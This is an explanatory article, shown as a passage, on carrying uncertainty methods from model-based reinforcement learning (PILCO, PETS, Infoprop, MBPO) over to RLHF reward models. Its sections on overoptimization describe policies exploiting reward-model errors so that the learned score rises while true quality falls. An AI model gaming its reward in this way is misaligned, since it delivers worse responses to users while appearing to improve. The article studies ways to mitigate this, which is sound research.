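# Transferring uncertainty methods from model-based reinforcement learning to learned reward models

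## Learned models, learned rewards and why optimization exploits both

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. The rule that maps situations to actions is called its policy. Real trials are often slow, expensive or dangerous, so engineers frequently train the policy against a learned substitute, such as a neural network. In robotics, the network usually predicts how the machine will move, while in chatbot training it predicts which answer a person would prefer. Both networks make mistakes, and a policy trained against them for long enough tends to favor the actions whose results they overrate most.

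Robotics researchers have a well-developed response to this exploitation. They estimate where the learned model is unreliable, then keep the policy out of those regions or at least penalize it for entering them. More recently, other researchers have tried the same approach on language models. Whether it works there depends on how similar the two cases are.

### A policy inside a learned model of the world

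A standard teaching example, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also uses, is CartPole: a cart on a track with a pole balanced on top. The state at any moment consists of four numbers, namely the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push to the left or to the right. The reward is 1 for every time step in which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track. The policy's aim is to maximize the return, which is the expected sum of rewards over time:

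$$\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The remaining part is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. For CartPole, the rule follows from textbook mechanics. Nobody can write it down accurately for a real robot with worn gears and slipping wheels, so model-based reinforcement learning learns it from data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common loop. The robot runs its current policy for a while and records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A neural network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next state from the state and action. The policy then trains on simulated sequences,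 or rollouts, in which the dynamics model supplies every next state. The robot runs the improved policy to collect more transitions, and the loop repeats. This is attractive because simulated training takes no robot time. A small one-wheeled robot using a version of this loop learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving.

The trouble is that the policy's return inside the model and its return in the world are different quantities. Suppose the recorded data for CartPole contain no cases in which the pole leans more than ten degrees, and the network happens to predict, wrongly, that a pole at eleven degrees stays put. A policy can then earn a perfect score in simulation by tipping the pole to eleven degrees and leaving it there. On the real cart the pole falls over. Frauenknecht and colleagues give the usual formal statement of this model exploitation:

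$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat\eta(\pi)-C$$

where $\hat\eta(\pi)$ is the return under the learned model. The policy may do worse in the world than in the model, by up to $C$. The size of $C$ depends on how badly the model's predictions differ from reality in the region where the policy uses it, and on how many steps the rollouts last, since small errors pile up.

### A language model trained on human comparisons

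Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. This model is the policy, which takes a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$. No equation defines a good response, so the reward has to come from people. People find it easier to compare responses than to grade them or write their own, so the developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. They repeat this many thousands of times.

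To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for each response and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to every response's reward for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

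The reward model is normally a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the network's parameters. If the network scores the chosen response two units higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it has the pair the wrong way round by two units, the loss is about 2.13, and the update pushes the scores towards the right order.

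Next comes optimization against those scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the policy matches the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and large when the policy often produces responses that the starting policy almost never would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026. Policy-gradient algorithms, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the traditional choice, optimize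 the objective in small steps. Each step samples responses, scores them, subtracts the penalty, and raises the probability of the responses that did better than expected.

The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, it equals $-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

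and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$ itself. This formula deserves a second look, because the learned reward sits in an exponent. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by a single unit becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to its rivals than it should be.

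Best-of-$n$ sampling applies the same pressure without any training. The policy draws $n$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The divergence of the resulting distribution from the starting policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 6 for a thousand draws.

### Why a maximizer finds the errors

A policy or best-of-n sampler can exploit errors through selection alone, without any intent to cheat. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is scored with a random error of standard deviation one. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. That average rises to about 1.5 with 10 options and about 3.2 with 1,000, and for large $n$ it grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log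 n}$, even though the chosen option is still worth zero.

So far the only loss is accuracy, because the winner is worth zero, like every other option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomized experiments, points out that someone who only wants to pick the best treatment can tolerate an inflated estimate of it, as long as the pick is right. If all scores are equally noisy, subtracting an allowance for the noise lowers each score by the same amount and doesn't change the choice.

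Optimizing a learned reward does real harm only when the model's errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose 900 responses are of a familiar kind, truly worth 0, and the reward model scores them with an error of standard deviation 1. Another 100 are strange, truly worth −1, and the model scores them with an error of standard deviation 3. The best-scoring familiar response gets about 3.2 on average, and the best-scoring strange one about 6.5. Choosing the highest-scoring response will therefore almost always return a strange one, worth −1. This is worse than choosing at random, which would give −0.1 on average, because the search favors the responses whose scores are least accurate. A method that could tell which scores had larger errors could usefully subtract a penalty from them.

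Accuracy on past data does not guarantee accuracy on the option a model rates highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model's average error on historical data is arbitrarily small, yet its top-rated option has a predicted outcome close to the best achievable and a true outcome of zero. The historical data hardly ever included that option, so the mistake about it barely raised the average error. The construction is artificial, but optimization changes which cases come up, just as it does in the CartPole example.

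### The experiment with a gold reward model

In RLHF, this failure is called overoptimization. The learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at its training task, getting high scores from the reward model, and would keep getting them on new prompts.

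Measuring the effect with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models, using PPO and best-of-n, and tracked the scores that both the small and gold models gave.

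The curves have a characteristic shape. With the square root of the KL divergence on the horizontal axis, the small model's score climbs and goes on climbing. The gold score climbs with it at first, flattens, reaches a peak and then declines. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the researchers fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

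where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of divergence above). In the best-of-n formula the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone entirely at twice that distance. The team chose this form from runs with up to 1,000 draws and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both softened the decline, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

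Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different causes. One is ordinary noise, spread evenly over all responses. If true quality and noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the learned score is real. True quality still rises with the learned score, so this kind of noise can never turn the curve downwards. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

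In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy nearer the start of the curve, but the gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Still, one would expect this result, because the penalty discourages every departure from the starting policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable on the new policy's outputs.

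The gold model is convenient, but it leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they really want. Still, the shape of the curve has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits about as well for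 their smallest reward models, so the exact form is less certain than the main finding that the amount of safe optimization grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. This is a good reason to want methods that get more out of the data already collected.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and the proposed analogy

Those methods depend on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. For example, a robot on loose gravel slides a little differently each time, however often it has driven there, so the uncertainty about how it will slide is aleatoric. If the same robot has never driven on ice, its dynamics model has epistemic uncertainty about ice, which data from driving on ice would reduce.

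In reward modeling, an example of aleatoric uncertainty is a pair of competent poems about autumn on which readers split 55 to 45. Asking another thousand readers would measure the split more precisely, but the next reader's choice would be just as hard to predict. An example of epistemic uncertainty is a reward model trained on short everyday answers that has to score a forty-page legal brief. Aleatoric uncertainty is common in preference data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. The danger in optimization is mainly signaled by epistemic uncertainty, which marks the places where the model may give a high score without evidence to support it.

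The proposed analogy pairs the two settings like this:

| Role | Model-based reinforcement learning | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-in | Dynamics model | Reward model |
| State | Physical state of the system | Prompt |
| Action | Control input, such as a push | Complete response |
| Data | Observed transitions | Human choices between two responses |
| True environment | The physical world | Human judgment, or the gold reward model in experiments |
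| Source of exploitable error | Wrong next state | Wrong score |

The match between the two settings is imperfect. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's transitions are deterministic, because each new word is added to the text so far, and that the uncertain quantity is the reward. The standard setup also has only one step, a prompt followed by a response, so errors can't compound over a long rollout. Finally, the transitions used to train a dynamics model include the outcome it has to predict, but the comparisons used to train a reward model don't include scores.

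Researchers have drawn three conclusions about applying these methods to reward models. Coste and colleagues hold that the methods carry over. They train several reward models and lower the score of any response on which the models disagree. Others hold that reward models share the errors that matter, so they can all overrate the same bad response, and agreement among them is weak evidence that a response is good. A third view is that pessimism should apply to whole reward functions. On this view, one keeps every function that is plausible given the comparisons and judges a policy by the function that scores it lowest.

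## How model-based reinforcement learning measures its model's uncertainty

All three views start from tools that robotics researchers built for dynamics models. Engineers need to measure how unreliable a model is in each region before they can keep a policy away from the unreliable ones. An ordinary neural network outputs only a predicted next state, with no indication of whether its training data contained a thousand similar cases or none.

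### PILCO and Gaussian processes

*PILCO* (probabilistic inference for learning control; Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) was an influential early approach to model uncertainty. Many different functions fit a small set of recorded transitions. If a learner picks one of these functions and simulates a long rollout, the rollout soon reaches states the data don't cover, and after that the predictions are essentially arbitrary. PILCO instead averages over all the plausible functions.

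A Gaussian process makes this averaging practical. It is a probability distribution over functions, built on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. PILCO measures similarity with the function

$$k(x,x')=\alpha^2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (x-x')^\top\Lambda^{-1}(x-x')\Big)$$

where $x$ contains the state and the action, $\alpha^2$ is the overall variance of the unknown function, and $\Lambda$ holds the squared length scales, which determine how quickly similarity fades with distance. For a new input $x_*$, the prediction is a Gaussian with mean and variance

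$$m=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad v=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

Here $y$ lists the recorded outputs, $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of recorded inputs, $k_*$ holds the similarities between the new input and the recorded ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The variance formula takes the uncertainty before any data and subtracts the amount the data remove.

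With a single recorded transition at $x=0$, $\alpha^2=1$, a length scale of 1 and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the variance is 0.01 at the recorded point, 0.64 one unit away and almost exactly 1 three units away, where the transition has almost no effect on the prediction. PILCO's model predicts changes in the state, so its mean prediction far from the data is no change, and the large variance there shows that this prediction is a guess.

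To evaluate a policy, PILCO passes a Gaussian over the current state through the model, computes the mean and variance of the result, and passes a Gaussian with that mean and variance through the next step. This approximation, called moment matching, gives a formula for the expected cost of a whole rollout. PILCO can then differentiate the formula to find how to change the policy's parameters.

PILCO learned to swing up and balance the pole on a real cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down, from 17.5 seconds of motion. The earlier methods it was compared with had needed at least ten times as long. Deisenroth and Rasmussen also tested whether the variance mattered by running the same procedure on a simulated cart-pole with the Gaussian process's mean predictions and no variances. Learning failed because the initial data contained no states near the upright position, and the planner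 treated the arbitrary predictions for that region as exact.

PILCO treats model error as fresh noise at every step, a simplification that Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge. A wrong model may well be wrong in the same direction each time. A hundred independent errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 1, but a hundred identical ones add up to 10. In their simulations, PILCO's predictions still usually weren't overconfident, because moment matching tends to overestimate the variance.

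Gaussian processes became impractical as the tasks grew. The matrix $K$ has a row for every recorded transition, and the standard way of inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows. The similarity function above also assumes smooth dynamics, but a robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found a Gaussian process method slightly better than their own on cart-pole but couldn't feasibly run it on their larger tasks. Neural networks can handle large datasets and abrupt changes, but they overfit small datasets, which is where an estimate of uncertainty is most useful.

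### An ensemble of probabilistic networks

The usual replacement is a probabilistic ensemble, a few neural networks that each predict a distribution over next states. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) developed the general method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and Chua and colleagues adapted it to dynamics models.

Each network has two outputs for every state variable, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the observed next state $y$ under the corresponding Gaussian:

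$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\log\sigma_\theta^2(x)}{2}+\frac{\big(y-\mu_\theta(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2(x)}+\text{constant}$$

where $x$ is again the state and action, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The second term punishes errors that are large compared with the predicted variance, while the first makes it costly to predict a large variance everywhere. Suppose the squared error in some region averages 0.25. Leaving out the constant, the average loss is 10.2 if the network predicts a variance of 0.01 there, 0.72 if it predicts 4, and −0.19 if it predicts 0.25, which is the minimum. The network can therefore learn how noisy each region is from the transitions alone, without anyone labeling the noise.

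This works only where there is training data. The loss contains no term for unvisited states, so the variance output there can take any value, and Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes exploded. They prevented this by keeping the variance between the lowest and highest values it reached on the training data, but a bounded variance still doesn't show whether the network was trained on similar states.

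The model's uncertainty can be measured by comparing the predictions of several networks. Chua and colleagues used five, each with its own random starting weights and its own bootstrapped sample, made by drawing $N$ transitions with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, some of them more than once. Near the data, the loss pushes all five networks towards the same predictions. Far from the data, the loss doesn't constrain them, so their predictions depend on their starting weights and samples. To demonstrate this, Chua and colleagues fitted two networks to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle of the range. The two fits nearly coincided where there were points and tended to separate where there were none.

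Researchers disagree about whether bootstrapping helps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse, because each network trains on fewer distinct examples. They also found that random starting weights and a random order of examples produced enough variety. With or without bootstrapping, the members should be accurate individually and make different mistakes.

### Separating noise from lack of data

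The ensemble now provides five means and five variances for each prediction. The law of total variance combines them:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(\mu_e(x)-\mu_{\text{avg}}(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $E$ is the number of members and $\mu_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of their means. The mean of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part, otherwise known as ensemble disagreement. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split for a network with a probability distribution over its weights. An ensemble replaces that distribution with five equally likely settings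 of the weights.

Suppose each of five ensemble members predicts a variance of 0.25 for a robot's position after its next step. If their means are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the average is 1.0 and the epistemic variance is 0.004, so nearly all of the total variance of 0.254 is aleatoric noise. If their means are 0, 2, 1, −1 and 3, the average is still 1.0 and the aleatoric variance is still 0.25, but the epistemic variance is 2.0 and the total is 2.25. More data could barely improve the first prediction, while the second is close to a guess because the members disagree so much.

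The total alone can't distinguish these situations. If all five members had agreed closely on the mean and each had predicted a variance of 2.246, the total would also have been 2.25, but collecting more data would have barely reduced it. Depeweg and colleagues ran into this problem with 750 test points that were dense in three regions, sparse in between, and noisier in some places than in others. Using an entropy version of the split, they found that the total uncertainty did not identify the sparse regions, while the epistemic part was high there.

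They then used each measure to choose which data to collect next. The epistemic measure led to clearly better predictions on two of three problems and about equally good ones on the third, where the two measures had similar shapes. But the quality of the split depended on how they approximated the distribution over weights. One approximation gave results similar to those of a slow, highly accurate sampling method, while others, including a standard one, did not.

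### Planning with PETS

Chua and colleagues' full algorithm is PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". It has no separate policy network. At every time step, a planner searches for a good sequence of actions inside the model, in five stages:

1. The planner draws many candidate action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. For each candidate, it places 20 imaginary copies of the robot, or particles, at the current state.
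3. It moves each particle forward one step at a time. For each step it takes one ensemble member, computes that member's mean and variance, and draws the next state from the resulting Gaussian.
4. It scores the candidate by its total reward, averaged over the particles, and shifts the distribution of candidates towards the best scorers. It then draws again.
5. After several rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the true next state, and the planner starts over.

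The central idea of model predictive control is to carry out one action and then replan. This limits the damage from bad long-range predictions, because the robot never follows a plan for more than one step.

Trajectory sampling, the third stage, either switches each particle to a randomly chosen member at every step or keeps it with the same member throughout. Keeping the same member fits the idea that the world follows one fixed set of rules that the data haven't determined. It also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole rollout, by comparing the spread among one member's particles with the spread between the members' averages.

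Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks. The best-known is half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 state variables and six motors. On every task, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, which learns without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials. On half-cheetah, PPO needed 125 times as much data as PETS, and soft actor-critic, a more data-efficient method that is also model-free, needed eight times as much.

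They then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The full probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except cart-pole. A single network with a variance output came second overall, an ensemble of networks without variance outputs came third, and a single plain network came last. A single network has no ensemble disagreement, so much of its improvement over the plain network must come from training with a variance output. The method of moving particles through the model mattered much less than the choice of model.

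A useful side effect of uncertainty is that this planner gives little weight to what it can't predict. Over a long rollout the particles drift apart, and the average reward at distant steps depends little on the candidate actions. A single plain network predicts only one future, and with it, performance on half-cheetah dropped when the planner planned too far ahead.

PETS maximizes the average predicted reward, though, without subtracting anything for disagreement. If four ensemble members predict a crash and the fifth predicts an enormous reward, the average can still favor the action. Penalties and limits on rollouts address this problem, and both require the measurement described so far.

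### Infoprop and the problem with trajectory sampling

Trajectory sampling became the standard way to run an ensemble forward. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in the variant that picks a new member at every step. In the example with means from −1 to 3, the robot's real next position has a variance of about 0.25, if the members have estimated the noise correctly. Trajectory sampling produces positions with a variance of 2.25, because picking a member at random adds the members' disagreement to the noise. The policy then trains on positions with about nine times the real variance, and each distorted state becomes the input for the next step.

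Trajectory sampling's variance of 2.25 is correct as a forecast for someone who doesn't know which ensemble member is right. But a policy in training needs simulated experience that resembles real experience, and a separate warning when the resemblance is poor. Infoprop provides both.

It begins by fusing the members' predictions into one Gaussian. For a single state variable, the fused variance $\bar\sigma^2$ and mean $\bar\mu$ are

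$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma^2}=\frac1E\sum_{e}\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_{e}\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

so members that predict less noise count for more. Five members that each predict 0.25 give a fused variance of 0.25. This differs from the usual way of combining five independent instruments, which would divide the variance by five and give 0.05. Frauenknecht and colleagues avoid that step because the members' predictions may be correlated, and nobody knows by how much. They chose a rule, covariance intersection, that doesn't require the correlations.

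Infoprop then computes the epistemic variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$ as the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$. Next it draws a state $\hat s$ by ordinary trajectory sampling and treats it as a noisy reading of the state that the real world would have produced. The correction is the same as in a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a position from imprecise sensors:

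$$K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2},\qquad \tilde\mu=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2$$

The weight $K$ is the share of the total variance that comes from real noise. Infoprop draws the next simulated state from a Gaussian with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. The two earlier examples come out like this if the sampled state happens to be 2.0:

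| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 2, 1, −1, 3 |
| Variance under trajectory sampling | 0.254 | 2.25 |
| Weight $K$ on the sampled state | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Corrected mean $\tilde\mu$ | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Remaining variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Variance under Infoprop, over many samples | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Infoprop leaves the sample almost unchanged when the ensemble members agree, and pulls it most of the way back to the fused mean when they disagree. In both cases, the simulated states have a variance of 0.25 over many draws, the same as the estimated noise.

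The remaining variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain the real state still is, given the simulated one. Infoprop converts it into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and adds up the entropies along the rollout to decide when to stop. Drawing directly from the fused Gaussian would be simpler and give the same spread, but Frauenknecht and colleagues explain in their later paper on model uncertainty that it would lose this warning that the rollout has become too uncertain.

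The derivation assumes that, in the region where the algorithm uses the model, the ensemble members' predictions are right on average and don't underestimate the noise. In a test on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 20-step rollouts from Infoprop stayed much closer to the recorded data than trajectory-sampling rollouts from the same ensemble. Policies trained with Infoprop matched or beat the best earlier method of this type on several standard tasks.

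A better measurement of uncertainty evidently doesn't guarantee stable training, however. Training on a simulated humanoid was unstable even though the simulated data still matched the real data. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the networks that estimate future reward overfitted to the clean data. On the hopper task, the strictest filter on uncertain predictions gave the cleanest data, but learning was also unstable until they added a standard stabilizing technique.

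### Eleven minutes on a real robot

In one demonstration of Infoprop, a one-wheeled robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race in 11 minutes. Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe (2025), in *The Mini Wheelbot*, designed the robot for learning experiments. It balances with the help of a reaction wheel and can stand up by itself after a fall. It is difficult to steer because no motor turns it directly and its turning motion depends heavily on the contact between wheel and floor.

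Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, trained the robot to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible, without a hand-built physics simulator. They first collected one minute of data by driving it with a joystick and an existing controller. They then followed the usual loop of driving and retraining, with the training running on a computing cluster. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real interaction. Five minutes later, it reached its best average speed of 0.5 meters per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller, and had learned to use slip to take fast corners.

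The comparison slightly favors the method because the older controller wasn't designed for racing. Subhasish and colleagues also describe only one training run and don't report how ordinary trajectory sampling would have performed on the same robot. Still, the run shows that an ensemble can learn dynamics as difficult as wheel slip from a few minutes of data, accurately enough to train a policy that works on the robot.

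### What the measurement relies on

Every transition in these experiments gives a numeric next state to compare with the dynamics model's prediction. For example, if the model predicts that the robot will be at 1.0 and it ends up at 1.4, the loss uses the difference. For the Wheelbot, the recorded state is itself an estimate from the robot's sensors. The predicted variance is an estimate of the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded states.

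The members' predictions also come in fixed units. If one member predicts 1 meter and another predicts 3 meters, they are 2 meters apart, and the epistemic variance adds up the squares of such distances. If each member measured from a different zero point, the same calculation would show disagreement even between members that predicted identical motion. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that researchers understand uncertainty much less well in models that work from camera images. Those models predict a learned internal summary of the scene instead of physical quantities such as position and speed.

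Finally, the members have to make different mistakes away from the data. Suppose that in some unvisited region, each of five members has an error with mean zero and variance 2.5. If the errors are independent, the expected epistemic variance is 2.0, and the expected squared error of the average prediction is 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error rises to 2.3, but the expected epistemic variance, which is supposed to warn of that error, falls to 0.2.

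Random starting weights and bootstrapped samples make the members' predictions differ, but they can't remove an error whose cause all the members share. If a faulty sensor reads 2 units too high in every recording, all five members will learn to predict values 2 units too high, and they will agree closely.

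## How model-based reinforcement learning acts on that uncertainty

Model-based methods differ in how they handle regions where ensemble members disagree. The PETS planner averages over the members and gives these regions no special treatment. Later methods give up some possible improvement to protect against the model's errors. Some keep rollouts short or cut them off where the members disagree, some lower the reward there, and the strictest treat those regions as forbidden.

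### Short rollouts from recorded states

The simplest precaution is to use the model for only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, turned this into an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which many later methods build on.

Their analysis derives a bound, $C$, on how far the true return can fall below the model's return. They measure model error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and this distance averages 0.01. $C$ is then 198 for rollouts as long as the task itself, even for the policy that collected the data. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so they can never differ by more than 200, and the bound rules out almost nothing.

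MBPO therefore picks a state at random from the recorded data, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and stores the simulated transitions. It does this many times. Each of these branched rollouts starts from a real state, so errors have only $k$ steps in which to build up. The gap for branched rollouts simplifies to

$$C=\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

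where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because they contain more of the current policy's own behavior, but they increase the second. One more step lowers the bracket by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and raises it by $\epsilon_m$. With $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.10 or more.

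A more cautious version of the bound assumes that the model's error grows by twice the policy's shift. Under that assumption, $\epsilon_m$ always exceeds $\epsilon_\pi$ and the best rollout length is always zero, meaning the model should not be used. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly the error grew in practice as the policy moved away from its data. It grew more slowly for models trained on more data, and they use this result to justify short rollouts.

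The MBPO experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that most of this field uses. On Ant, a four-legged walker, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but fixing them at a single step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were reasonably accurate but trained worse policies than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. With short rollouts, the model's predicted returns tended to be lower than the real ones, so the policy apparently wasn't exploiting the model.

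A rollout of one step contains almost no information about an action's later consequences. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a policy trained only on the rewards inside extremely short rollouts becomes short-sighted. MBPO avoids this with a value function, $Q(s,a)$, a separate network that estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

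$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and has nothing to do with the bootstrapped samples used to train ensembles.

### Stopping where the members disagree

A fixed rollout length can be too long for some rollouts, because the model may be reliable for ten steps through familiar states but unreliable for a single step into unfamiliar ones. Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, proposed masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), which generates a batch of simulated transitions, ranks them by uncertainty and trains only on the most certain ones. The uncertainty score is the KL divergence between the prediction of the ensemble member that generated the transition and the combined prediction of the others. In rollouts of several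 steps, M2AC keeps a smaller share of transitions at each successive step, averaging a quarter.

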